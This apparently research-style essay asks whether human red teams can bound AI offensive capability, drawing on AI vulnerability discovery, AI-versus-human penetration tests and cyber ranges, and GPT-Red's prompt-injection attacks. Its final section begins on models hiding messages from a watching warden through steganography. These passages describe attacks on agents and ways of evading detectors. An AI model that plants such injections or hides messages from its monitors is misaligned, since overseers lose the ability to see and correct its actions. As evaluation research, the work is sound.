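VulnCheck notes that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings to the ledger since September but only 15 fixes. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of these figures, accepts part of the criticism but notes that the ledger omits partners' fixes to their own software. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*, Mozilla alone fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. That is more than the total number of fixes in the ledger.

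The number of fixes is a poor measure of attacking ability because it depends on how fast maintainers work, and an attacker can use a flaw until someone fixes it. The duplicates are also weak evidence against the model. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, many of them repeated the model's other findings, so they inflate the total without being false.

False reports are a more serious objection. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had analysed 34 of them by early November. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, and he had confirmed six as low-severity. That is far below the 94.2% accuracy Anthropic claims for its findings, partly because Anthropic had begun to offer maintainers a scanner whose results the maintainers check themselves. In October it said it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates because it lacked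 the people to review more.

So confirmation still takes a lot of human labour, at least for defenders. Attackers looking for memory errors need less of it, because a standard tool detects these errors when the program runs. When Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox flaws that Opus 4.6 had found and that had been checked this way, all 112 were real. This fits the prediction about quick, checkable feedback. People will probably stay ahead longer where no such tool exists.

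### What people still do better

Kara Sprague, chief executive of HackerOne, thinks people are still better at some of this work. HackerOne runs programmes that pay outside hackers for the flaws they report. In the interview *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026), Sprague said that AI is good at finding familiar types of flaw at scale but less reliable when the weakness depends on how a business operates, such as a refund process that someone can abuse or an approval step that someone can bypass. Sprague said people are also better at judging what a flaw would mean for the organisation and which flaws to fix.

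The explanation is plausible, although HackerOne has an interest in human hackers remaining valuable. An abused refund doesn't crash anything, so to recognise the flaw an attacker has to know what the business meant to allow, which may not be in the code. In a HackerOne survey, 72% of security researchers named business logic flaws as their fastest-growing category, and 68% said they had moved towards more complex bugs because of AI. These answers show where people expect to make money, which is only indirect evidence of what models can't do.

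Carlini and colleagues offer some contrary evidence. Mythos Preview found many logic flaws in web applications, including several that let a stranger become an administrator. They say the model can reliably distinguish what code is supposed to do from what it actually does, though their near-perfect automatic check doesn't work for such flaws. However, the intended behavior may be less obvious for a company's refund policy than for a login page. Sprague declined to say how long the human advantage would last.

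Sprague also claimed that a crowd of people brings more variety than a collection of models, which matters for red teams. Models trained on similar data and given the same target might all find the same vulnerabilities.

### How many flaws remain unfound?

An experiment by Echo suggests that different models find mostly different flaws. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Echo ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on the same three open-source projects with the same instructions and checks. The models produced 446 findings, which Echo reduced to 121 distinct issues by removing repeats, false positives and unreachable flaws. Of these, 100 were each found by only one model, 20 by two models and 1 by all three.

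Such small overlap suggests that many more issues remain. If three searches had covered nearly everything, they would mostly have found the same things. Chao's estimator, which ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed, turns this into a number. Let p be the chance that one scan finds a given issue. Summing over all issues, the expected number that three scans miss is Σ(1 − p)³. The expected number found exactly once is 3Σp(1 − p)², and the expected number found exactly twice is 3Σp²(1 − p). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result about sums of products, gives

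[Σp(1 − p)²]² ≤ Σ(1 − p)³ × Σp²(1 − p).

Writing f₁ and f₂ for the numbers found once and twice, the number missed is therefore at least

f₁² / (3f₂) = (2/3) × 100² / (2 × 20) ≈ 167.

That makes at least 288 issues in total, so the three models together found at most 42% of them. As a rough check, suppose there are 288 issues and each scan has a one-in-six chance of finding any given issue. On average, three scans would find 100 issues once, 20 twice and 1.3 three times, which is almost exactly what Echo got.

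The estimate relies on several assumptions:

- The scans are independent. If the models share blind spots, the true number of unfound issues is higher than 167. If they specialise in different kinds of flaw, it is lower.
- The models are equally good at finding each issue. Differences in ability push the estimate up, and Mythos did produce more valid findings than the others.
- The 121 issues are real and distinct. A false report that slips through will usually come from one model only, which inflates f₁. If 30 of the 100 single finds were false, the estimate would drop from 167 to 82.
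- Every issue that counts is one the models could find. The estimate leaves out flaws that no such model would ever find, including any that only people can see.

It is also unclear how much of the variety comes from differences between models. Two runs of the same model might overlap just as little, and then rerunning it would add nearly as much as using a new model. The source of the variety hardly matters for a human-set bound, because an attacker can either rerun one model or use several.

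Suppose the developers fixed all 121 issues that the three attackers found, and a fourth attacker of similar ability then scanned the original code. With a one-in-six chance of finding each issue, the fourth attacker would find about 48, of which about 28 would be new. After Echo's checks, 26% of the issues were rated high or critical. If the same share held for the new ones, the fourth attacker would still have about seven serious issues to exploit.

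Echo compared models only with one another, so its results don't show how much a human team's findings would overlap with a model's. They do show that a better attacker can miss issues that a worse one finds. GLM-5.3 cost $22 to run, against $303 for Mythos, and was the least reliable of the three models at judging what an attacker could exploit, yet it found valid issues that both of the others missed. A human team could likewise be better than a model on average and still miss issues the model would find. Evaluators could check for this by splitting their experts into two groups that work separately and comparing what they find. If the groups' findings overlap as little as those of Echo's models, the team's results can't be treated as an upper limit on what another person or model would find.

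## Do models exploit obscure system details that experts overlook?

Settings, protocols and components that are harmless on their own can be dangerous in combination, even if none of the code is faulty. Suppose a company lets every employee read a folder of old backups. One backup contains the password of a forgotten printer service, and that service is allowed to log in to an administrator's computer. Three people may have made these choices years apart, each for a sensible reason, and a reviewer who checked them one at a time might approve all three. An employee who combined them could take over the administrator's computer. Security professionals call such a sequence an attack path.

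Attack paths are hard to find by inspection because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of parts in a system. Fifty settings form 1,225 pairs and about 2.1 million groups of five, nearly all of them harmless. Searching one file at a time, as Anthropic's agents did on OpenBSD, could miss an attack path because no single file contains the mistake.

Breadth of knowledge should therefore matter more here than depth in one speciality. Suppose an attack path has five steps, each depending on a different fact that 30% of experts know. If knowledge of one fact is independent of knowledge of the others, a team of ten has an 87% chance of collectively knowing all five facts, but only a 2.4% chance of including someone who knows all five. The team would have to pool its knowledge at the right moment, without knowing which facts matter.

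### Ten professionals on a university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes the most direct comparison, which dates from 2025. Ten professional penetration testers and several AI agents attacked a large research university's live computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Each attacker got an account with a student's permissions. The professionals received $2,000 each and were asked to work for at least ten hours.

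The researchers built one of the agents, ARTEMIS, themselves. In it, a supervising model assigns other models to separate targets, with up to eight working at once in this study, and a checking module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. The researchers ran one version on GPT-5 alone and another on a mixture of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Findings earned points for severity and for how hard they were to detect and exploit.

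| Place | Attacker | Valid findings | Reports submitted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best human | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 9 | 11 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Second-best human | 8 | 8 | 90.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 | 11 | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 4 | 7 | 38.6 |
| 13 | Lowest-scoring human | 3 | 3 | 25.4 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 4 | 5 | 19.4 |

The mixed version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. It cost $59 an hour, almost exactly what an average American penetration tester earns. The $18 an hour cost in the study's abstract was for the GPT-5 version, which came seventh and got five of its eleven reports wrong.

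GPT-5 finished seventh, eleventh or last depending on the software around it. Three other agents found nothing, two because they refused the task and one because it stalled. An evaluator who tried only the weakest of these set-ups would have concluded that the professionals were far ahead.

The ten professionals together found 49 different vulnerabilities, compared with nine for the better version of ARTEMIS. But both versions got into one server that none of the humans could. Six of the professionals had found a vulnerability in a remote-management server with a modern web page. An older server on the same network had the same vulnerability, but its encryption was so outdated that modern browsers wouldn't open its page, and the professionals gave up. ARTEMIS works from a command line and doesn't need a browser. The humans knew how to exploit the vulnerability, but they lacked a way past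 an obscure obstacle, or the patience to look for one.

Graphical interfaces, by contrast, put ARTEMIS at a disadvantage. Eight of the ten professionals found a critical flaw that let them control Windows machines through a remote console. ARTEMIS struggled with the console's graphical interface, reported some minor misconfigurations and moved on. It also reported successful logins when the server had only sent it back to the login page, a mistake that anyone looking at the screen would have noticed.

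Lin and colleagues then gave the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS hints about four vulnerabilities that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed. With the hints, it found each one at least once. Lin and colleagues concluded that ARTEMIS had more trouble recognising a weakness than exploiting it. This is evidence against the idea that broad knowledge is enough to spot weaknesses, at least for the models of 2025.

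The professionals probably left large gaps too. Their valid reports add up to 69. Eight people found the remote-console flaw and six found the one in the newer management server, which leaves 55 reports covering 47 flaws. At least 39 of those flaws must have had a single finder, and at most 8 can have had exactly two. For ten searches, Chao's estimator of the number missed is

(9/10) × f₁² / (2f₂) ≥ 0.9 × 39² / (2 × 8) ≈ 86.

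So the team may have missed more flaws than it found. This estimate depends on the same assumptions as the one for Echo's three models, and differences in skill between the testers raise it. More time would also have helped the team, since a normal penetration test lasts one or two weeks.

The contest had other flaws. The winner had begun studying the network from outside before the official start. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked. There were too few participants for Lin and colleagues to test whether the differences were statistically significant.

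Models have also improved since 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete the institute's expert-level hacking exercises before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them. The university ranking is therefore a poor guide to how current models would perform. Trouble with graphical interfaces may be the first weakness to disappear, since developers have been training agents to use ordinary computer screens.

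### Five steps through AISI's own cloud

*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a later two-week exercise in which AISI tested several frontier models on a staging copy of its own research platform. The copy had the same defences as the real platform but no real data. In the scenario, the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access and aimed to reach other researchers' data or steal credentials.

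The staff had a coding agent review the source code, had an autonomous agent probe the live system, and had a security researcher steer a model and approve its every action. The autonomous agent and the steered model both found a way for an ordinary user to reach other people's work and data without the victims doing anything. The attack required five independent steps. One model found it for under £150, and the whole project used less than £1,000 of model time.

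AISI's engineers called the path "comprehensible but unintuitive" and thought a routine review would probably have missed it. They could follow every step once they saw it, so they seem to have had the necessary knowledge but missed the combination, which is a failure of coverage. However, a routine review is a much lower standard than a determined human red team, and AISI had no human team attacking the platform without a model. A good team of penetration testers might have found the same path in two weeks, probably at a much higher price.

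Reading the source code worked less well. It produced the most reports of "high" or "critical" problems, but many were less serious than the model rated them or impossible to exploit. Some were deliberate compromises by the engineers, and others were already handled elsewhere in the code. Sorting them out took so much of the most experienced engineers' time that this approach, though the easiest to start, required the most human labour.

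The difference fits the earlier prediction about quick, checkable feedback. An agent in a live system can try a combination and see whether it works, while a model that only reads code has to infer how components will behave together, and someone else has to check the result.

### A network with no planted route

AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks for measuring attacks. One range, The Last Ones, takes an expert about 20 hours and has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a newer version succeeded in six of ten. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts.

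The designers of The Last Ones planted a route for attackers to find. This makes progress easy to score, but it limits what the range can show about whether models find attacks that experts overlook, because a model that follows the planted route has found something people had already thought of.

AISI's next major range, Zero Energy, removed this limit by having no planted route. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, a US security company that specialises in attack paths. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises ranges with "known completion paths", so Zero Energy was a departure for both builders. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review the security design. The work took five months.

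Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* describes the company's network, which has separate corporate, management and research sections. Its defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators and automated protection on individual machines. A model starts on a computer with a network connection but no login credentials. To succeed, it must obtain a stored credential belonging to the research section's main administrator. AISI gave the models this goal but no hints.

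The results, which AISI published on 1 December 2026, were lopsided:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median cost was $168, less than an average American penetration tester earns in three hours.

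Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. AISI had kept raising its forecasts of cyber capability during the year, but progress still exceeded them, according to CursDeGuvernare's Romanian report *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. Evidently, even specialists in testing models can misjudge how long a system they know well will resist one.

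Twelve successes in twelve runs is also good evidence of reliability. The calculation that turned 300 failures into an upper limit can turn these successes into a lower limit. Setting p¹² = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.78, so if the runs were independent, GPT-6.2 Astra's chance of success on this network is at least 78% with 95% confidence. Only six months earlier, *AgentCyberRange* (2026) had found that frontier agents missed hidden points of entry and that their results varied widely from run to run. But the model attacked the same network in all twelve of AISI's runs, so they can't establish how often it would succeed on others.

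The models' methods fit the argument about breadth. They drew on communication protocols, operating system internals and cryptography. They formed hypotheses and tested them with experiments, combined what they learned from different machines, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on any of its earlier ranges. It is hard to say how much of the success came from breadth rather than from being better at research generally. To separate the two, AISI would have to compare the models with people on this network and on an equally hard one that required only one specialism.

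### Had the experts found a way in?

Zero Energy is stronger evidence against a human-set bound if skilled people had looked for a complete route and found none. AISI describes the network as having no known attack path. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports second-hand, citing a summary by Madrobot, that the NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete route to the goal.

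Even if it is right, a design review checks what the builders intended, not the network they built, which is what an attacker faces. The five months also covered designing, building and securing the range, and nobody has reported that a human red team spent weeks trying to break into the finished version. Zero Energy therefore doesn't establish that a red team would have missed the models' routes.

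Organisations often treat a network as safe because competent people designed it, others reviewed it, and nobody can see a way in. The Zero Energy result counts against that assumption. Zero Energy met all three conditions, and two models still got through in all 23 of their completed runs.

### The router

Part of the explanation is that AISI had misconfigured a router and its checks had missed the error. The models could therefore reach protected internal services from their starting computer without first breaking into the outer machines, though they still had no credentials. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's description of this as starting "from a position of assumped compromise".

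The error seems to weaken the result. AISI meant to test whether a model could break into a hardened network and then move through it, but the wrongly configured router let the models skip much of the break-in. The NCSC's review also counts for less, because the design it reviewed would not have included a route through that router. If the router had worked as intended, the models might have needed much longer or failed.

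The error was probably not enough on its own, however, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably faced the same router and never succeeded. The models also had to gain administrator access to the research section, starting from internal services they could reach but not log in to. AISI thinks this part involved original security research.

The error arguably makes the result more useful as evidence about what experts overlook. It was the kind of weakness in question, a setting in one component that undermined protections elsewhere. Specialists built the network, nobody planted the error, and AISI's checks missed it, but the models exploited it. If AISI had claimed that an attacker would have to break into the outer machines first, it would have been wrong and had no reason to suspect so.

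Mistakes like this are also normal. If a network has 1,000 settings that matter and its builders get each one right 99.9% of the time, they have a 37% chance of getting them all right. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) reports that avoidable human errors in setting up other cyber tests let frontier models reach real systems. A bound that holds only if the builders made no mistakes is of little use for real networks.

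An experienced penetration tester attacking the finished network might well have noticed early on that machines were reachable when they shouldn't have been, so none of this proves that people would have missed the error. AISI plans to fix the router and to test models starting both outside and inside the network. If it also tested human experts from both positions, it could find out which part of the attack the models do better than people.

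### Other protections that were missing

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results don't apply to the public versions. This hardly matters for a bound set by humans, because evaluators can't rely on the model refusing to try.

Some weaknesses in the network matter more. AISI had to switch off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login details, because it didn't work well on the simulated machines. Attackers often use stolen login details to move through a Windows network, so turning it off may have made the attack considerably easier. The software updates also dated from before September 2026, so the network may have contained flaws that vendors had fixed by the time AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

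The network was also small and had no cloud services, real users or leftover old equipment. AISI points out that few organisations now run everything on their own premises. A more realistic network could be harder or easier to attack, because it would have more machines to search but also more forgotten settings and combinations of them. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said Zero Energy may be more secure than many live networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

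The results may also understate what the models can do. AISI expects that better supporting software, a larger budget or a person steering the model could improve the results. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI calling the findings "a floor, not a ceiling".

### Hardened targets and live defenders

The biggest gap in Zero Energy was that no person or AI system watched for signs of an attack and responded, although automated protection ran on the machines. Irregular's September 2026 assessment of GPT-6 Astra suggests that this gap matters a great deal.

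That assessment included 22 short, self-contained tasks. Astra averaged 100% on simulated network attacks and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only 52% on evading security defences, where GPT-5.6 Sol had averaged 51%. On ten longer scenarios that required planning and recovering from mistakes, Astra averaged 59% and Sol 27%. Astra succeeded at least once on nine of the ten.

Evasion barely improved between the two models, even though one succeeded every time on Zero Energy and the other never did. AISI's range depended mostly on skills at which Astra had improved, and required little evasion. The 52% is a rough figure because it comes from only some of the 22 tasks, but the lack of progress on evasion is striking next to the gains elsewhere.

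This may be because attackers get poor feedback. An attacker usually knows when a break-in has worked but may never find out that it set off a silent alarm. If so, people could stay ahead of models for longer at quiet attacks than at attacks in general. But Irregular did not test people on the same tasks, so 52% may already be better than most professionals would manage.

AISI's cloud exercise had a similar result. The autonomous agent found a path that engineers considered unintuitive, but it did not follow it stealthily. Although a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of its activity, a more advanced one detected repeated attempts to use credentials and unexpected network traffic.

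Astra failed against Irregular's fully hardened targets but succeeded on AISI's "hardened" network. The two organisations were testing different things. Many of Irregular's challenges set the model against a single real product, where it may have to find a new flaw in well-defended software. AISI's network had many components, so an attacker could look for a weakness in how they fitted together. It also had the router error and lacked some protections. Astra's results may differ because models get further against a complicated system of ordinary strength than against a single very strong component, though differences in budget could also explain some of the gap.

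One of Astra's finds for Irregular was an obscure detail of an up-to-date phone, where an app with permission only to read text messages could also change or delete them. To find this, Astra had to work out how the phone's own components handled permissions. It tested its method on databases it had created before trying it on the target message.

A model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" level by exploiting zero-days, but also by devising and carrying out new strategies against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy is close to the second case, though there are doubts about how hardened it was.

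In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Haigh called the result a significant step up but warned against treating it as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He said it was also not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks without human help. He advised organisations to assume that any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is out of date.

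That advice also applies to bounds set by human teams, since a team's failure to get into a network in 2025 doesn't predict what GPT-6.2 Astra would do there. According to Diario TI, Haigh also expects such attacks to be detectable, but adds that detection only helps if defenders react in time. Astra's fastest run lasted just over five hours, so a security team that reads its alerts the next morning could be too late.

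Even a model that is bad at hiding can exceed a bound on undetected attacks if it gets in often enough. Suppose a human red team gets into a network in 20% of attempts and goes unnoticed in 90% of those, so 18% of its attempts are undetected successes. A model that always gets in exceeds this figure if it goes unnoticed more than 18% of the time. To keep the bound, the defenders would have to catch at least 82% of the model's attacks before they succeed, and an exercise with only human attackers can't show whether they would.

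## Are models better than people at attacking other models?

Prompt injection means planting instructions in the text a model reads, such as an email or a web page, so that the model obeys the attacker instead of its user. Human and machine attackers can face the same target, scenarios and test of success, so the comparison is more direct here than on real software or networks. As late as October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues) still called human red-teamers the most effective source of attacks tailored to a particular defence.

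### What people managed in 2025

The human results come from a three-week public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran in late 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes, making about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models across 41 scenarios. In each scenario, an agent was working on an ordinary task, and the attacker controlled one piece of what it read. To succeed, the attacker usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and then give its user an answer that showed no sign of it. People succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against the most robust model, Claude Opus 4.5, and in 8.5% against the least robust, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

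The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) recommends such contests in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* because people keep adapting their attacks to the target, as real attackers do. Dziemian and colleagues call their success rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to attacks of this kind because participants, unlike most real attackers, could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for.

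Human attackers set that bound, and it depends only on how much they knew. It may well hold for an equally skilled attacker who knows less, but not necessarily for a more skilful one who knows as much.

### How OpenAI trained an attacker

Four months after those results came out, OpenAI described GPT-Red, a model it had trained to attack other models. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained it further by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for getting results. *GPT-Red* reports that this took roughly as much computing power as the same stage of training for a recent production model.

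In each round of training, a second model, the defender, has to carry out an ordinary task. GPT-Red gets a harmful goal and control of one part of what the defender will read. It drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the response and revises the draft, then submits a final version. It gets no reward if it changed something a realistic attacker couldn't reach. Otherwise, it earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one for ignoring the attack and finishing its task. The defender therefore can't do well by refusing to do anything.

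The practice keeps getting harder because both sides improve. Once the defenders resist a type of attack, it stops earning rewards and GPT-Red has to find another. In a smaller trial, OpenAI saw the attacker's success rate dip each time the defender caught up. Later versions of the attacker beat earlier ones against almost every version of the defender, so the attacker wasn't simply forgetting old methods as it learned new ones. A fixed collection of human attacks doesn't get harder in this way, and a defender can learn to resist all of it and still be vulnerable to new attacks.

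OpenAI also needed more than one defender, because attackers trained against a single model tended to settle on one narrow style of attack. With many defenders that had different weaknesses, the attacker learned to probe for the particular weakness of the model it was attacking. In one experiment with nine defenders, attacks that broke one often failed on the others.

### 84% against 13%

OpenAI then built its own replica of the competition, with scenarios GPT-Red had not trained on, and chose GPT-5.1 as the target. In its announcement, *GPT-Red*, the company says the attacking model succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%.

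GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the human average when it had to write a single attack without testing it. It did clearly better when it could query the target, but GPT-Red was still far ahead.

The improvement from querying the target fits the prediction that quick, checkable feedback helps models most. In another OpenAI test, an attacker that refined its attack after each query beat one that used the same number of queries for independent attempts, especially when the number was large. The earlier example, in which a model needed 53 runs to overtake ten testers, assumed that every run starts afresh, so an attacker that learns from its failures would need fewer runs.

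Training seems to have helped most on difficult targets. On ten data-theft tasks, GPT-5.5 matched GPT-Red on the easy ones but stopped making progress on the harder ones, where GPT-Red kept finding attacks that worked.

### What the 13% leaves out

The 13% can't be the share of the competition's scenarios in which somebody broke GPT-5.1. Dziemian and colleagues' benchmark, a sample of the successful human attacks, includes 109 attacks that broke this model, with at most nine from any one scenario. People must therefore have broken it in at least 13 of the 41 scenarios, or 32%. The true share could be much higher, because GPT-5.1 only joined for the last wave of the competition. If 20 scenarios were open by then, 13 would be 65%.

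So the 13% is probably an average over individual human attacks. The paper describes GPT-Red's result as an average too, and pooling several runs would presumably raise it. OpenAI compares only averages, but a bound set by humans depends on the pooled results.

An average is also a poor measure of the best people in such a crowd. Anyone could join, and the 50 busiest participants did about 88% of the work. One person wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Participants chose their own targets and didn't know which model was which, so their situation was very different from that of an expert team with three weeks to break GPT-5.1.

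The criteria for success may also have differed. In the competition, even when a robust model took the harmful action, its final answer met the remaining criteria only 24% to 46% of the time. Dropping those criteria would have multiplied people's success rate by two to four. If OpenAI's replica used looser criteria, that explains part of GPT-Red's lead. But quadrupling people's 13% success rate would give only 52%, so looser criteria are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

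GPT-Red may also have had better feedback. In training it could often see the probability the target assigned to each piece of its own output, whereas the human participants saw only the agent's responses and the judges' scores for the attacks they submitted. But the competition probably helped the humans by running most models, including GPT-5.1, with reasoning switched off. The one model that Dziemian and colleagues tested both ways was somewhat easier to hijack without reasoning. If OpenAI left reasoning on, as it did in its later tests, GPT-Red faced the harder target.

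OpenAI ran the study on its own models with an attacker, GPT-Red, that it doesn't release, so outsiders can't repeat it. GPT-Red had also trained against models closely related to GPT-5.1. It might do worse against another company's models, since even among the models it trained on, an attack that worked on one did not always work on another.

GPT-Red did succeed against at least one live system after being given only a description and a simulation of it. The system was an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, and GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals, including getting the agent to sell an expensive item for $0.50. OpenAI didn't report a human attempt at the same goals.

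### Which grade of success?

GPT-Red far outperforms the typical member of this crowd. It probably outperforms the best member too, but OpenAI published no individual scores to compare it with.

Whether it beat the whole crowd is less certain. Together, people broke GPT-5.1 in at least 32% of scenarios, and perhaps far more. In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), the competition's organiser notes that successful attacks kept arriving at a roughly constant rate, with no sign of a plateau. Many of these attacks reused an earlier idea, so the number of broken scenarios may not have grown as steadily.

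There is less evidence that GPT-Red finds attacks people wouldn't think of. OpenAI says an early version discovered a novel class of attack, but participants in the 2025 competition had already used that class in thousands of attempts, and it had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified. It worked for people 4.3% of the time across all models, while OpenAI reports success rates above 95% on GPT-5.1. The two tests were too different to compare directly, but they suggest that people had already thought of the attack and GPT-Red was much better at carrying it out. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports another type of attack that GPT-Red found in simulations, but human researchers had already published work on it in 2024.

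On this evidence, the model's advantage comes more from skill and effort than from covering more kinds of attack. OpenAI warns that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses. But the model can still break a bound set by human red teams if it makes a familiar attack work more often.

### No human attack worked on GPT-5.6

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train its next model, GPT-5.6. It then tested GPT-5.6 with human attacks from the competition that it had kept out of training, and none of them worked. (The automatic grader counted one success, but a person found that this was a grading error.) GPT-Red, making new attacks in a replica of the same competition, still succeeded in just under 4% of attempts. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the success rates for indirect attacks as 3.77% against the Sol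 version of GPT-5.6, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna.

An evaluator who had only the human attacks would have set the upper bound on the success rate of attacks against Sol too low. GPT-Red's success rate against Sol was 3.77%. By the 3/n rule, about 80 independent failures with no successes are enough to put the 95% upper limit below that. The competition's full benchmark has 2,679 attacks. If OpenAI replayed all of them and they counted as independent failures, the limit would be about 0.1%, and GPT-Red's rate was more than thirty times that.

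Even GPT-Red's success rate may underestimate what models can do. GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so an equally good attacker with a different style might get through more often. GPT-5.6 was also much less robust on OpenAI's hardest tests, where it resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. Those tests used GPT-Red's strongest attacks or kinds of task missing from GPT-5.6's training.

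The bound that failed was weak, however, because people wrote those attacks for the models of 2025, and attacks on weak models seldom work on strong ones. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the more vulnerable models, none worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Nasr and colleagues also found that people attacking live can defeat defences that stop every attack in a fixed set. A live human team might have broken GPT-5.6 in some attempts, possibly more than 4%. The result is evidence against bounds based on replaying old human attacks, which Nasr and colleagues describe as a common way to test defences.

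How much a 4% success rate matters depends on how well repeated attempts work. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of getting through Sol after 18. An older result suggests that they are not fully independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks got past that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If those attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with 100. Repeated attempts evidently work in some scenarios but almost never in others. A model that resists 95% of single attempts can therefore still fail in most scenarios when the attacker has 100 attempts.

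## Can a human red team bound a model's ability to hide messages?

An attacker usually gets some sign of success, such as a program crashing, access to a server or the target model obeying, but a hidden message succeeds when nobody notices anything. If experts search a model's output for secret messages and find none, there may be none, or they may be too well hidden for the experts to find.

Steganography means hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one. Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories gave the field its standard illustration in 1983 and published it in *The Prisoners’ Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (1984). Alice and Bob sit in separate cells and want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but a warden reads every letter and will punish them if he suspects a secret message. Encryption wouldn't help, because the warden would recognize a page of cipher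 as secret even if he couldn't read it. Wang and Moulin write in *Perfectly Secure Steganography* that cryptography protects the value of a message, while steganography protects its presence.

In Simmons's version, the letters carry extra data that proves who wrote them. As Simmons later summarised in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, the prisoners can give up some bits of this protection against forgery and use the same number for hidden messages. With 20 bits of authentication, a forger has about a one-in-a-million chance of guessing correctly. If the prisoners use ten of those bits for secret messages, the chance rises to about one in a thousand, and the visible letter stays the same. Under reasonable conditions, detecting this channel would be as hard for the warden as breaking the underlying cipher, so even in 1983 the hiding depended more on mathematics than on the prisoners'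 cunning.

Evaluators could use humans to bound a model's ability to hide messages in two ways. They could have people try to smuggle messages past a detector and assume that a model would do no better, or they could have experts search a model's output and treat finding nothing as evidence that it contains no hidden messages. The mathematics of detection poses problems for both methods.

### Relative entropy

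In 1998 Christian Cachin proposed treating the warden's task as a statistical one. Suppose the warden knows how likely Alice is to write each possible letter when she has nothing to hide. Call this distribution P, and call the distribution of her letters with hidden messages Q. The relative entropy between them, in bits, is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)],

where the sum runs over all possible letters x. It measures how much evidence an innocent letter gives, on average, that it is innocent. It is zero only when P and Q are identical. As Wang and Moulin recount, Cachin called a scheme ε-secure if its relative entropy is at most ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero.

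A relative entropy of 0.01 bits per letter is very small. It is about what you get if Alice mentions the weather in 50% of her innocent letters and 55.9% of those with a hidden message, and the letters are otherwise alike. A warden could read her letters for months without noticing the difference.

### A limit on every detector

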